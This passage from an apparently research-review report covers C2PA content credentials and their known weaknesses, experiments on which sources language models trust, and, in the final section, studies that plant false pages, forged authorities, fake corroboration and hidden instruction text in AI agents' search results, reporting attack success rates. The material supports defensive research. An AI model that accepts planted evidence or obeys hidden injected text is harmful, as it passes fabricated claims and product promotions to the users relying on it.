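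C2PA manages this list through a conformance programme that opened fully in October 2025. According to Young and colleagues, the programme certifies signing products, validators and certificate authorities, and governs how certificates are issued and revoked. The programme replaced an interim trust list. Quinn (2025), in slides for the IPTC, explained that the interim list would take no new entries, but files signed while their certificates were in date would always count as valid under the older trust model.

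The change leaves a gap because, by mid-2026, Google's Pixel camera app had passed the programme but no dedicated camera had. An agent that accepts only the official list would therefore recognise the signer of a snapshot from a recent Pixel phone, but not the signer of a professional's Leica picture. It should record the Leica picture as having an unrecognised signer, not a bad signature.

An agent needs additional information to learn which organisation vouches for a file. C2PA removed identity statements from its main standard, and a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, now handles them. The IPTC's list of verified news publishers can connect certificates to newsrooms. C2PA requires validators to include its own list and recommends that they let users add others. So a developer who wants an agent to identify newspapers from their signatures has to add the IPTC list separately.

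Validators may also keep an "address book" of individual signers, which must start empty and can be added to only by the user. An agent could track an anonymous photographer's record itself, but even if that record was good, under C2PA's rules it couldn't mark the photographer's key as trusted without asking the user.

### Five security goals and how they fail

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested whether the C2PA standard does what people expect of it. The team, which includes a researcher from the US National Security Agency (NSA), examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme. They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. Such an analysis usually assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable and searches systematically for ways an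 attacker could combine genuine messages to make honest parties believe different things.

In a summary that also covers versions 2.3 and 2.4, Golaszewski and colleagues list two security goals that C2PA claims and three more that they consider essential:

| Goal | Claimed by C2PA? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect changes to the credentials | Yes | Validators may accept stolen keys |
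| Validators detect changes to the covered part of the file | Yes | Validators may accept stolen keys |
| The signing software and the validator agree on the timestamp | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Conforming validators agree with one another | No | Loose rules and missing version information |
| Validators detect changes anywhere in the file | No | Signers can leave bytes out of the hash |

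They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. The stolen-key problem is the most serious because it defeats all of them. When a key leaks, the authority that issued its certificate can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if validators check whether it has been revoked. C2PA made that check optional out of concern for privacy. The one method it permits is a live query to the authority about a single certificate, which could reveal whose files a reader is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues want the check to be mandatory, and point out that downloading a full list of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better.

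Under C2PA's definition, a manifest is invalid if a check reports its certificate as revoked, so a validator that never runs the check can still treat a manifest with a revoked certificate as valid. Researchers tested this with an AI image that someone had got a Nikon camera to sign. More than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another conforming validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

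If an agent doesn't check for revocation, one stolen key can keep raising f, the share of fakes with a good signature. The agent should run the check itself if its validator doesn't, and treat "not checked" as a weaker result than "checked and in good standing".

An attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed claim and keep the same signature, because nothing in the claim refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp on an image, and the Verify tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so an attacker could use its stamps to make an old signature look recent, but not to make a recent one look old. A photograph of last year's flood could then pass as this year's. The researchers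 suggest putting timestamped evidence among the signed assertions, where nobody can swap it.

The excluded bytes are a deliberate feature that lets a photographer, for example, remove a location without breaking the signature. But Google's Pixel 10 Pro placed its location data in an excluded range, and when the researchers changed the location in one of its pictures, a conforming validator displayed the false location and reported no problem. The researchers would instead handle such removals with additional signatures. An agent can partly protect itself by using only fields that the hash covers, if its validator reports which fields those are.

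Dishonest signers can abuse the same feature. In 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan described how a signer could exclude part of a file, obtain a trusted timestamp, and change that part afterwards. The timestamp would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the excluded content existed when the timestamp was issued.

The researchers also found that a genuine file can stop validating. An image that Arizona's Secretary of State signed in a pilot project validated in January 2025 but failed in two widely used tools a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months. C2PA's specification describes a manifest from an ordinary camera as remaining valid indefinitely. An agent that treated every failed validation as tampering would have wrongly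 concluded that Arizona's election office had published an altered image. Agents need to check why validation failed and should treat an expired certificate roughly like a missing signature.

Some of these findings count against C2PA more than others. C2PA never promised to protect every byte, and its two claimed goals fail when an attacker has obtained a key. When the key is safe, a valid signature still shows that nobody has changed the assertions or the covered part of the file. The complaint about unprotected bytes is still fair, because a reader who sees a location in a conforming validator will naturally assume that the signature covers it.

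Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, January 2025 guidance from the NSA and partner agencies, supports wide adoption but calls the field "nascent and rapidly evolving". An agent can follow both if it treats a signature as one piece of evidence and never lets it decide an important question alone.

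### Real pictures that look fake, and the reverse

Some attacks leave every signature intact. Young and colleagues describe one in which the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly signs the result as AI-modified. If a validator shows only an "AI" label, the real event looks invented, and anyone embarrassed by the photograph can dismiss it as fake.

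Their remedy is to display more of the manifest, including the region that changed and a small image of the original. An agent can make good use of these details because it can read the full manifest every time, which few people would do. It could report that AI altered a patch of sky but the people are the same in both versions. This works only if the signing software recorded the region and the agent can examine images.

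The reverse attack makes a generated picture look like a photograph. The attacker removes the picture's credentials and signs it again with a key stolen from a device, adding a claim that a camera took it. The cryptographic checks all pass, so the defence depends on someone discovering the theft and on trust lists and revocation checks reflecting it. Until then, the agent has to rely on other evidence, such as whether anyone else photographed the same event.

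Young and colleagues argue that manifests work better when paired with watermarks. They considered media that a secure online service had created and signed, with a watermark in the pixels and a fingerprint in a database, both pointing to a stored copy of the manifest. They listed 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce. Only 20 gave high confidence, and these came down to two situations:

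- The file contains a valid manifest whose hash matches the content.
- The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the content.

The second situation is less common than it might sound. The watermark can survive when a platform recompresses an image, but the hash will no longer match, because it changes with any change to the bytes it covers. So the pairing fully restores trust only when a platform strips the manifest and leaves the image data alone. If the watermark survives and the hash doesn't match, Young and colleagues classify the result as low confidence and advise against showing it to the public, though they would make it available to forensic investigators.

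An agent could treat a low-confidence match as a lead. If the watermark leads to a stored manifest with a small image of the original, the agent can compare that image with the copy it found and look for the original on the signer's own site. However, the agent may have trouble getting access to a detector. Attackers who can query a detector freely can use its answers to learn how to defeat it, so Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before anyone makes detectors public. They also expect advanced attackers, such as states, to be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

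### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

Pairing a manifest with a watermark helps only if somebody compares them. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced images with a valid manifest that described human editing and a watermark that identified the same pixels as AI-generated. Each signal passed its own check. The researchers call this contradiction an Integrity Clash.

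The researchers used Meta's Pixel Seal tool to add a 256-bit watermark to 500 images generated by Stable Diffusion XL. They then attached one of two manifests. One disclosed that AI had made the image. The other recorded an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for the source type. The Verify tool reported the first version as AI-generated and the second as human-edited. Its only warning in either case concerned the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves. A certificate from a recognised authority would have removed that warning.

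They then tested a simple joint check that flags any image with a valid manifest, no AI disclosure and an AI watermark. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 contradictory ones. The researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot three quarters of those 2,000 before signing them. The detector counted a watermark as present if at least 75% of its bits matched. Unmarked images matched on about 50% of bits, the rate expected by chance, and every watermarked image matched on at least 90%.

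The perfect score needs careful interpretation because the experiment used one strong watermark, nobody tried to remove it, and the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection. They also tested no signed camera photographs, which are the files that a false alarm would harm most. Accidental alarms shouldn't be a concern if the bits from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, since the probability of 192 or more matches out of 256 would then be below one in a quadrillion.

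A deliberate false alarm is a more realistic danger. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier attacks that transplant watermarks from one image to another. Someone could put an AI watermark on a real photograph and get the result signed, which could make the joint check label it an "authenticated fake". A contradiction between the two signals shows that at least one is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* concludes more cautiously that such a disagreement gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

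Nemecek and colleagues also say that C2PA permits signers to leave out an AI origin, but the rules are somewhat tighter than that suggests. Since version 2.1, a standard manifest has had to record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, and C2PA's implementation guidance calls for a source type on newly created content. Signers can still leave out an AI origin when the software opens an existing file, because it doesn't have to check for a watermark. The researchers propose requiring that check, which would catch honest mistakes and some dishonest uses.

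### What the newer versions fixed

C2PA has released three versions since the one that Golaszewski and colleagues analysed in full:

| Version | Changes that bear on these problems |
|---|---|
| **2.3** (January 2026) | Software can record which version of the standard and which trust list it used; certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is; plain text and live video can carry manifests |
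| **2.4** (April 2026) | The standard gains a section on AI disclosure |
| **2.5** (October 2026) | Supported signatures include ML-DSA, which is meant to resist quantum computers |

Recording the version should reduce disagreements between validators, though C2PA leaves it optional. Golaszewski and colleagues credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions. But version 2.3 also added exclusion ranges to another hashing method, to give signers more flexibility over what to leave out of the hash. The researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They last revised the full study in June 2026, so their results don't cover version 2.5.

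The security levels may be the most useful change for an agent. A data centre can guard its signing keys more closely than a phone or camera that its owner physically controls. In August 2026, Buchanan showed that an owner who takes control of an Android phone can make it sign fabricated pictures. According to Young and colleagues, the conformance programme now defines and enforces levels that distinguish these cases. An agent could use a higher f for low-security certificates instead of one average for everything with a valid signature.

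In February, C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text, beyond PDF and Office files, as one of the main additions in version 2.3. This matters to agents too, but its benefit may be limited because software that extracts or cleans a page could drop the invisible characters that carry the manifest. A paragraph quoted on another site also wouldn't match a hash of the whole article.

Defenders of the standard point to the conformance programme as the larger advance. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* presents it as part of a shift from credentials that products merely support to ones that people can rely on. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an early version of the programme, which may since have become stricter, certified products largely on what companies reported about themselves, without examining source code or product behaviour. Until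 independent testers examine the products, an agent should treat a product's place on the list as evidence of who made it, but only weak evidence that it is secure.

### Flaws in the checking software

Validators open files from untrusted sources, which exposes them to attack. In one six-month period of 2026, Adobe disclosed more than 100 vulnerabilities in the open-source C2PA libraries it maintains for the Content Authenticity Initiative. Some let a file bypass signature verification, and others could let an attacker read or write files on the machine running the validator.

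A high count of disclosed flaws can partly reflect closer inspection, and users can usually fix a disclosed flaw by updating. But an agent encounters hostile files more often than most software does, and it may have access to its user's documents and accounts, so checking a picture's credentials without isolating the validator could be more dangerous than ignoring them. To reduce this risk, the agent's developers should run the validator in a separate process that can't reach those documents and accounts, and pass only the result back to the agent.

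The initiative's Python, JavaScript, Swift and C++ libraries all build on the same core code. Two validators that use this code will probably share its mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence. An agent would learn more from a second check with one of the existing independent implementations.

### How long the signatures will last

The signature algorithms in version 2.3 all use either RSA or elliptic curves. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could break both by working out a private key from the public one. The planned replacements mostly rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standard for lattice-based signatures is ML-DSA.

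NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-DSA as FIPS 204 in August 2024. Later that year, its draft transition plan (IR 8547) proposed to stop allowing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

The post-quantum replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are newer, so researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in them. In 2022, researchers used ordinary computers to break two candidates, the signature scheme Rainbow and the key-exchange scheme SIKE. Neither relied on lattices, as ML-DSA does, so those attacks don't carry over to it.

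Nearly all existing C2PA signatures use the older algorithms. An agent has no good reason to discount these signatures today, but its developers should plan in case it has to later.

A broken signature algorithm would affect old files as well as new ones. Once attackers can calculate a signer's private key, they can produce a signature that looks several years old, and the agent can't distinguish it from a real one by checking the signature. A timestamp from before the break would help, because the attacker couldn't have obtained it for a file that didn't exist yet. But time-stamping authorities sign their timestamps, so the attacker could forge those too if the authority used a broken algorithm. Archives can avoid this by adding a quantum-resistant timestamp while the old signature is still sound. Since version 2.2, C2PA has let software add timestamps to a file in a later manifest, so a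 newspaper could do this for its back catalogue without signing every picture again.

The switch will also cause some false alarms. C2PA forbids validators to support any algorithm not listed in their version of the standard, and version 2.3 doesn't list ML-DSA. A validator built to that version can't confirm an ML-DSA signature, even on a genuine file. An agent therefore needs an up-to-date validator, and it should record an unfamiliar algorithm as "could not check", not as evidence of forgery.

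## Experiments on which sources language models believe

A certificate or web address may identify who issued a claim, but the language model inside the agent still has to weigh that name. Researchers have measured how models do this mainly by showing them two competing items, changing the source names attached to the items, and recording how the choice changes. In these experiments, a "preference" for a source means only that its name makes the model more likely to choose an item.

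### A default ranking of sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. To keep what the models had learned in training from affecting the results, they used 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and built 7,440 pairs of tables that differ in one fact. For example, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gives the equally plausible 14 August 1987, though neither is correct because she is fictional.

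The sources were invented too. They included government bodies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers with names like "The Herald" plus a fictional place, social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals. Each model chose between the two facts once without sources and once with them:

preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when the registry supports A and a social media account supports B, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any leaning the model already had towards either answer. The researchers also showed every pair of tables in both orders, because many models favour a table based on its position.

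All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". The overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last, and 11 of the 13 models placed both institutions (government and newspapers) above both individuals and social media accounts. The overall ranking held under several changes to the prompt. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference for larger figures disappeared, so the models weren't simply favouring big numbers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

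These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, found that eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, broadly agreed on trusting institutions. Lee had each model make up a dilemma and choose between two types of source, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model would treat a real conflict between two pages.

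Schuster and colleagues then added a third answer, "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, this was the only justified choice, yet eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. A browsing agent built on a model like this could give its user one of two conflicting dates without mentioning the other.

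### Repetition can reverse the ranking

A second copy of a claim from the same source should add nothing. To see whether models follow this principle, Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media accounts and presented the accounts' claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| **Two identical tables, each from a different account** | 33.9 points |
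| **One table that lists both accounts** | 6.2 points |
| **Two identical tables from the same account** | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim when given two identical tables, whether they came from one account or two. Two accounts might be independent witnesses, so it would be reasonable for the models to shift somewhat towards their claim. But the first two layouts contain the same information, and the models shifted more than five times as much when the text appeared twice. Search results usually resemble the first layout, since each site that copies a press release gets its own entry.

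Other experiments suggest that the effect of repetition varies. In question answering with retrieved documents, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that distinct evidence changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer more than paraphrases of the same evidence when there were only one or two documents, but that paraphrases changed it more when there were more documents. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found in a simulated news feed that repetition specifically raised truth ratings in only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-4B. In Qwen2.5-7B, repetition raised every kind of rating, which looks more like familiarity than belief.

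Some newer models may handle repetition better. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 fictional scenarios that state where each report came from. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the choice of answer by only 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who relayed the same record changed it by 5.7. When the second speaker had a separate record instead, the choice changed by a further 58.7 points. The same switch to a separate record changed GPT-5.4's choice by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. These models can distinguish a copy from new evidence when the text gives each report's source. Web pages often don't, so an agent would first have to work out which reports are copies.

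Schuster and colleagues also tried to train the bias out of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models they tested. They trained a copy of the model to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. The training sources were newspapers and private individuals, while the test sources were government bodies and social media accounts. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source's claim conflicted with an unattributed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

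The fix carried over to new types of source, but the researchers tested it on only one small model and on neatly formatted tables. They note that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well on those tables. Deletion is harder on the web, because copies differ in wording and some apparent copies are real confirmations. The training also preserves whatever ranking the model started with, including any mistakes in it.

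### Real outlets and real searches

Experiments with invented sources show how models treat a type of institution, but an agent will mostly meet names its model already knows. In the ICLR paper *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) studied real news outlets, research journals and online shops. They gave 12 models pairs of items with equivalent content but different source labels and asked which was better. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another.

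The models' preferences for sources depended on the subject. Models chose a medical paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time, but a computer vision paper with the same label only 19% of the time. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This resembles what the theory recommends, which is to estimate a source's reliability separately for each type of claim. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

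Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models often chose the right-leaning article because it now carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. The name could therefore influence the choice more than the article's content did, though a model may choose an article to read without believing it.

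Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, moved closer to how browsing agents work. In this October study, 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, ran their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers classified each website as preferred or avoided by comparing how often a model selected items that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases where the agent picked only one of the two:

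| Where the two items came from | How often the agent picked the worse item (median) |
|---|---|
| **Worse item from a preferred site, better item from an avoided site** | 68% |
| **Both items from neutral sites** | 19% |
| **Worse item from an avoided site, better item from a preferred site** | 2% |

Differences between the listings could explain some of this gap, because the comparison checked only the requirements that a judge model could find in the title and text. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the site names and addresses while keeping the text the same. In every model and every domain, an item did better under a preferred site's name, with gains of 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. The effects were smallest in hotel searches and largest in shopping.

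In a further experiment, the researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products from made-up shops. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product in half the pairs, they showed almost no preference. A model can learn a shop's reputation from a real pattern in its training data and still apply it when the products are equally good. The experiment shows one way a preference can arise, but it does not show how commercial models acquired theirs.

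### Recognising a reliable source without relying on it

A language model's answers about which sources it trusts do not reliably predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139, direct questions produced a stronger preference in the same direction as the model's behaviour, but in 38 they produced the opposite preference. Khan and colleagues found that how closely answers matched behaviour varied widely between models and types of source. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but outlets with more followers when choosing between articles.

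Zhang and colleagues separated recognition from use more cleanly. In their October study, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record, then separately asked which claim it supported. They swapped the records and measured how much the second answer changed:

| Model | Recognised the better record | Change in its choice when the records swapped |
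|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 100% | 100 points |
| **Kimi-K2.6** | 100% | 88 points |
| **Grok 4.3** | 100% | 73 points |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 99% | 33 points |
| **GPT-5.4** | 100% | 6 points |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 99.5% | 0 points |

The benchmark sets no correct answer here, but Bayes' rule suggests one. If the two claims are otherwise equally likely, and the records reflect the sources' true accuracy, the odds in favour of the better source's claim are (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. A model forced to choose should therefore follow the better record every time, which would give a change of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol did this. Qwen3.8-27B recognised the better record almost as reliably as GPT-6 Sol but did not use it when choosing between the claims.

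A similar gap appears when models judge evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Amazon researchers Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources offered different estimates. In one scenario, a source reported customer retention from a survey of 2,400 customers with an impossibly narrow margin of error, which spanned 0.06 percentage points instead of about 3.5. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they caught the error at least 95% of the time. But in the discussion, across all the scenarios, impossible statistics gave a source about 74% as much extra influence as valid ones did. Some models described the figure as suspicious in their reasoning and then relied on it. The six included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

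To audit an agent, a developer therefore has to change a source or its record and check whether the agent's answers change. Asking the agent which sources are reliable or testing whether it can spot a flaw isn't enough.

### What instructions can change

General instructions to be fair have done little. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but this barely reduced the models' preferences and sometimes strengthened them. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition, which weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Pradhan and Goley's most detailed prompt named the exact statistical checks to run, but every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics under this prompt also gave less weight to valid ones.

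Models respond better to instructions that give them a criterion or information to use. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-Nano pick sellers on Amazon, and telling it to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. Song and colleagues found that telling agents that a site's address had no bearing on price changed their choices by at most 1.3 points. Telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference for its rival by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one assumption with another that could be false. Adding the same suitable price to both listings also weakened the preference, by 3 to 28 points, apparently because the agents had been using the site's reputation to guess the missing price.

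Zhang and colleagues tried combining facts with a rule in the prompt. Swapping the sources' records originally changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by only 1 point. Restating the facts about each source and its report raised this effect to 26 points, and a structured version of the same facts did no better. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised the effect to 64 points. These changes had little effect on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, so developers would need to test such a prompt on the model they plan to use.

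### Unfamiliar names and new websites

A model's view of a source is useful only if the model recognises the source. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, 53% when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% when it was identified by the address of its X page. Using the outlet's own web address caused no such drop. The model evidently did not connect the handle with the organisation.

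The model could not check this handle, though caution about an unverified handle would be reasonable. Khan and colleagues found that models that prefer a source generally also prefer another form of its name if the two look alike, and warn that impersonators could exploit this. A fake account with a convincing handle might be trusted more than a real one with an abbreviated handle. The agent's software should look up which accounts belong to an organisation and give the model the result.

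New websites are harder because nobody has rated them yet. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tried to rate sites from their articles alone. Their July study used 300 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, had rated as low, medium or high in credibility. A language model examined each article for factual errors, propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines without seeing the site's name. The researchers gave recent articles more weight:

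weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article two years older than the newest one thus gets a third as much weight. A decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no tests, turned the weighted results into a rating. The researchers tested the method on 60 sites, using only articles published after the release of Llama 3.3, the language model they used. Half of the sites were new, and the others were established sites with new articles. The method matched the official rating for 92% of the sites. GPT-5.5 matched about 56% based on its prior knowledge of the sites, and random guessing would match 33%.

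The method's mistakes came from sites with few articles. The set had only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral, so the method rated Fox News as highly credible when the official rating was low. For another site, act.tv, one article from 2025 had ten times the weight of each of four articles from 2016, so one error in assessing it changed the site's rating. The method made no errors on sites with at least eight articles, but an agent may encounter a site before it has published that many, and a forger could publish eight accurate articles before the first false one. Checking eight articles per site would also slow the agent down.

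Asking several models about an unknown site may not help much, because they probably share many of their mistakes. In an audit by Yang and Menczer, cited by Eldifrawi and colleagues, nine models' ratings of news sites correlated closely with one another (0.79) but only moderately with experts' ratings (0.50). The larger models often declined to rate little-known sites, which is better than guessing.

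### A sensible prior or an exploitable bias?

Without other information, it is reasonable to believe a civil registry over an anonymous account about a date of birth, because the registry's job is to record births and it has to answer for errors. A model that has learned this from its training data has a sensible prior, and some evidence suggests that models also have sensible priors about individual news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, ranked eight news brands much as Media Bias/Fact Check did, with a correlation of 0.88, though with so few brands the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which studied notes correcting posts on X, found that a larger share of rated sources had top credibility ratings in AI-written notes than in human-written ones.

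But most of the experiments on preferences can't show whether the deference makes answers more accurate. Schuster and colleagues' conflicts had no true answer, and Khan and colleagues' paired items had equivalent content. In Song and colleagues' experiments, some items were better than others, and the preferences often led agents to the worse one. However, a preference among shops is weak evidence about whether a ministry deserves more belief than a forum post.

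*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that one of 132 real news outlets had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and recorded how far the model's answer moved. They paired outlets with figures regardless of whether the figures were correct, and measured each outlet's reliability with a score that combines several rating systems.

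The models gave more reliable outlets little more weight than less reliable ones. When the researchers compared two outlets on the same question with the same size of error, the more reliable outlet changed the models' answers more only 51% or 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement made little difference. Newer and larger models were better at judging figures but no better at judging outlets. The newest model the researchers tested was GPT-5, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some later models use a track record well when the prompt states it.

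Asking a model to rate the outlet first helped a little. The ratings correlated moderately with the combined score (0.41), and the changes in the model's answers correlated with its ratings at 0.46. Errors in the ratings and failure to apply them compounded, so the correlation between those changes and actual reliability was only 0.089.

These results are compatible with Schuster and colleagues' much stronger ranking because that study compared types of source, such as a government body and a social media account, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news outlets with one another. The models seem to have a reasonable sense of which types of source deserve belief but make little use of differences in reliability within a type. This is some help when an agent knows only the type of source, but much less when it has to choose between two newspapers that disagree.

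The default ranking also does not depend on whether the institution actually made the claim. Models were more likely to accept a date when it carried the name of the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, which does not exist. In the earlier worked example, a claim attributed to a reliable source deserved a belief of only 0.27 before its origin was checked, but an agent that accepted the label would believe it at 0.95. An attacker can attach an institution's name to a claim and post it many times. An agent should therefore let an institution's name raise its belief only after its software has checked where the claim came from, and it should group copies together before the model counts them.

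## Experiments with planted pages, forged authority and false agreement

An attacker can exploit a model's preference for institutions just by publishing a page that looks institutional and getting an agent to read it. Researchers have tested this by planting false pages among an agent's search results and measuring the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent gives the answer the attacker wants. The agents could search and read, but they had no validator or list of trusted publishers, so they had to judge each page by its text, title and address.

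### One false article at the top of the results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, built four artificial webs of 19 or 20 sites each and had a language model fill them with linked articles. They made 43% of the sites unreliable, and because they controlled the content, they knew which articles were true. They discarded any question that a strong model could answer without searching. Each agent attempted the remaining 587 questions ten times, for 5,870 attempts per condition.

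In the attack condition, the agent's first search returned an extra article at the top of the results. This article contradicted the true answer with specific invented details, such as statistics and study names. The true articles were still available, and the agent could run an almost unlimited number of searches.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it | Average tool calls without it | Average tool calls with it |
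|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| **o3** | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| **o1** | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| **GPT-4o** | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The agents barely searched more when the false article was present, and they stayed confident. GPT-5's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.30 to 0.64. With the false article present, fewer than one in five of its answers were right. If the calibration error is all overconfidence, GPT-5 was still about 82% sure of its answers on average, compared with about 95% without the article, so a user would have had little warning of the errors.

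People answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were solvable. The 93% is a rough figure, though, because the researchers tested people on only a small sample from one of the four webs. The agents worked from a plain prompt with no advice about checking sources.

### Forged authority and manufactured agreement

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making a false claim look trustworthy in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* Their benchmark, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimisation, the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems will pick it up. The researchers gave 13 models 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents received real Google results in which the researchers had replaced the first result or the first three. Each attack promoted an invented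 product or service, such as a diabetes supplement called GlucoBalance Pro.

| What the attacker planted | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| **Hidden text in a page, worded as an instruction to the agent** | 0.3% |
| **Hidden text in a page, worded as evidence** | 2.4% |
| **A search snippet making a claim that the page itself doesn't contain** | 1.2% |
| **One page from a forged authority** | 14.2% |
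| **Three apparently independent pages** | 24.8% |
| **A forged authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both** | 37.2% |

The models almost never obeyed hidden instructions, which developers have trained them to resist, but they were much more likely to accept planted evidence. The last attack was the most successful on average, although the models should have given the review and the forum post no weight, since both openly relied on the forged authority.

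The researchers invented authorities rather than impersonating real ones. An attacker who invents a research institute can register a domain for it and sign every article, and the articles would pass every check on origin. The agent would need to find out whether anyone it already trusts has heard of the institute.

A document's style, which a forger can easily imitate, may influence agents even more than the institution named on it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents with false conclusions in the searches of two open-source research agents, each running on three models. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents were attributed to prestigious institutions, and in 46.2% when they were attributed to obscure ones. The rate was 61.0% for documents written like academic papers and 37.5% for those written like social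 media posts.

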